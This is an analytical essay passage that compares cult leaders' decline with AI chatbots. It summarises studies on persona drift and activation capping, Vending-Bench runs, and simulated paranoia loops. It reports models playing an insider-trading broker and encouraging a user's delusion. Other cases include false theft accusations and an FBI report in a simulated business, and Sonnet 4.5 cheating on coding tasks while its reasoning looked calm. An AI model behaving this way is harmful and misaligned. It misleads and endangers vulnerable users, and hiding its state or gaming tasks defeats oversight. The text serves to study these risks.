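Drift is also much easier to reverse than a human decline such as Jones's intoxication, which a practical question could not have ended. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous answer. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker who helped with insider trading. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it was back near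 the Assistant and refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the runs.

However, the user's state can keep a model from returning to the Assistant. In another conversation with Qwen, a mock user became convinced that the model was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real." The user kept sending the kind of message that causes drift, and the model stayed far from the Assistant.

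Lu and colleagues could limit the drift with a method they call activation capping, which stops a model from moving beyond a set point on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activation at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 10 and the position is 4, capping adds 6 times *v*, which moves the model up to 10. If the position is 12, nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that ask a model to play a harmful character, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the awakening conversation with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and no longer encouraged the delusion.

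None of the three was a frontier model when Lu and colleagues tested it, and none reasoned at length before answering. The users were also simulated. It is therefore unclear how far today's leading chatbots drift over weeks with real users. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an older finding that LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself, and suggests that a model without a human partner settles into whatever style its training reinforced most. If so, the Reddit users who pasted their chatbots' messages back and forth may have been reading styles that came from the models' training.

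### Lawsuits and prison

A court cannot take liberty, money or life from a model, so a lawsuit does not give it the kind of personal reason Asahara had to gamble on violence before the raid. Its owners and operators do have something to lose, but a company facing lawsuits over a chatbot usually has more to gain from changing or withdrawing it than from fighting on at its users' expense. Followers would then lose their model, which raises the same problem as retiring it.

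Followers could also see a lawsuit as persecution. Koresh had taught that outsiders would attack Mount Carmel, and the raid seemed to prove him right. People who believe a chatbot is a conscious prisoner might likewise see a court order restricting it as persecution, even without prompting from the model. This is an inference from Waco, and court orders so far have given them little to react to. One order, for example, kept a single alleged stalker's account blocked.

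### False accusations in a simulated business

Paranoia is the easiest form of decline for an AI to reproduce, because followers need only read or hear the accusations. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) found striking examples while testing whether models could run a small business. Each model started with $500 and a simulated vending machine, and had to order stock by email, set prices and pay a fee of $2 a day. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

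Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average result, finishing with about $2,218, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its shortest run it assumed an order had arrived before it had, could not restock the machine, and announced that the business was closing. The simulation kept deducting the $2 fee, and the model wrote to the FBI to report an "automated cyber financial crime". When automatic messages reminded it to continue, it answered that the business was dead, and it later listed further attempts to use the business as possible criminal activity.

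Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of taking its money and sending nothing. The goods had arrived, but the model had checked only once, before they came. It wrote to the supplier every day, cutting its deadline for legal action from thirty days to one second, and at one point demanded $30,926.50.

These messages fit the descriptive meaning of paranoia, as far as text can show a conviction. They also resemble Jones's reaction to defectors and reporters, in which each response to an imagined attack gave him a new reason for alarm. Checking the stock again later could have solved the original problem.

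The results do not support the idea that the models failed because they ran out of memory. Sonnet's sales stopped, on average, fifty-one days after its memory was full, and the correlation across models between a full memory and the end of sales was only 0.167. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, did worse with more memory. Some runs also recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash abandoned its business, then used the date on an old email to infer that the goods had arrived, and made some sales.

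All of these models are now old, and a better score by a newer one would not show whether it behaves the same way. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that a second version of the test lasts a simulated year and has a variant in which several agents compete. It also points out that such tests judge a model mainly by how much money it makes, which reveals little about why it succeeded or failed. A model could make a profit and still accuse a supplier of theft.

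### How a model and a user feed each other's suspicions

Nobody believed the accusations in the vending-machine test, but a chatbot's user might believe such accusations, and might even have suggested them. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes how suspicion could grow between a user and a chatbot. The user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot, which tends to agree, takes it seriously. The user sees this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and restates the suspicion more firmly. The chatbot's next reply depends on the whole conversation, including the firmer version, so it goes further too. Meanwhile, the user may talk less to people who would disagree.

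The researchers tested part of this in a simulation, with one copy of GPT-4o mini playing a worried employee and another playing the chatbot. The employee began each conversation by saying that colleagues had not invited them to lunch and wondering whether this was deliberate. The researchers varied how paranoid the employee was at the start and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced suspicion to one that asked questions. They ran 300 conversations of ten turns each, and another copy of the model then rated every message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

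The user's paranoia in one message predicted the chatbot's in the next (a coefficient of 0.450), and the chatbot's predicted the user's (0.374), after accounting for each side's tendency to stay as paranoid as it already was. A coefficient of zero would mean that one side's paranoia did not help predict the other's.

This supports the proposed loop only for GPT-4o mini. The researchers acknowledge that simulated users can show little about human thinking. The same model played both the user and the chatbot and marked the results, so any tendency to escalate a story would appear on both sides. Some of the chatbot's characters were designed to be suspicious. Two of the researchers, who are clinicians, say they have seen similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania, but they don't say how many. In Lu and colleagues' conversation about awakening, a different model, Qwen, encouraged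 a deluded user without being told to, though that user was not a real patient either.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) argues that the comparison with shared madness may be only a figure of speech, because the first person in a *folie à deux* must be psychotic and a chatbot is not. It adds that, without systematic research, nobody knows what most of the people in the reported cases are suffering from. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) reports that many of them already had mental health conditions. Soelberg allegedly brought his own suspicions to ChatGPT, whereas in most of the human groups the leader told followers who the enemy was.

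A chatbot that agrees with each user's private fears is probably less likely to cause group violence than a leader like Jones, who gave a thousand people the same enemies over the same loudspeakers. The chatbot may turn one user against his mother and another against her husband, which gives them no reason to act together. But a persona that users copy from one account to another could give them the same enemies, and a company that withdraws a model could become a common opponent for all of its devoted users. Studies of GPT-4o's users have not shown either of these leading to violence.

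### The people between a model and its followers

Most of the comparison so far leaves out any human intermediary between the AI and its followers. In practice, someone writes the instructions that shape the AI's persona, runs the online group or explains what the chatbot's messages mean. That person can drink heavily, fall ill, face arrest or come to believe in plots, so a group built around an AI can still have every trigger the human groups had.

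At Rajneesh's commune, Ma Anand Sheela's power came from relaying the wishes of a leader who was silent in public. An AI persona could give an interpreter the same kind of power. Residents of Jonestown could hear Jones slur his words, but followers who read only a persona's posts would be less likely to notice that the person behind them was drunk or frightened.

Interpreters may also have less power around a chatbot. Rajneesh's followers could not question him in private, but anyone with an account can question a chatbot and compare the answers. An interpreter would have to persuade followers that only one version of the persona was genuine. Sheela also largely controlled where Rajneesh's followers lived and whom they met, while the GPT-4o users who founded online communities had no such control over their members.

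The company's employees are intermediaries too. They probably have less influence over any one user than Sheela had over a follower, but they can change the model for hundreds of millions of people in a day.

### What a steady leader would change

An AI leader that never drifted, and whose maker never altered or withdrew it, would have no decline to set off violence. Having such a leader could have made a great difference in Heaven's Gate, because a guide who was not going to die would have given Applewhite's students no deadline. It would have mattered less in Aum, where members faced arrest for their own murders, and it might have made no difference in Uganda, where Mwerinde had no known decline. Some rows of the earlier illustration suggest that illness barely raises the chance that a doomsday group will kill. If so, a leader that cannot fall ill would reduce that chance only slightly.

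Followers and officials would also lose a warning if the leader were an AI whose persona stayed as fluent and kind as ever. A human leader's visible decline gives members a reason to leave and outsiders a reason to ask questions. Blakey, who had seen how badly Jones had deteriorated, later defected and warned the US embassy. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a model's output can also hide a dangerous state. Steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "desperate" made it cheat more often on programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, and in some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

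A leader's decline can also end a following. Dederich was arrested drunk and faced charges over the rattlesnake attack, and Amy Carlson's group split into smaller ones after she died. But a leader's decline is a poor safeguard, since members of the Solar Temple and Heaven's Gate kept killing themselves after their leaders died. Still, no human can lead followers for longer than a lifetime. A model with public weights has no such limit, and users can keep a persona going on other models after its original model is gone.

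But a company can observe its model far more closely than anyone could observe Jones. Anthropic proposes watching for spikes in signals such as "desperate" as a possible cue to look more closely at what a model is about to do. Lu and colleagues suggest using a model's position on the Assistant Axis as a live measure of drift. Outside the laboratory, both remain proposals, and Anthropic warns that training a model not to express emotion might teach it to mask the underlying signals.

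The company can also end the model's following by switching the model off, but this creates a deadline for followers, which a model that doesn't deteriorate would otherwise avoid. Retiring the model gradually, with notice and a replacement, should be less risky, by analogy with leaders who name a successor.

These checks depend on a company that runs the model and has a reason to monitor it. They don't cover a devotee who runs a copy on a home computer. If that copy starts producing replies that support the devotee's belief that the neighbours are plotting, the only person who could notice is the devotee, who already believes it.
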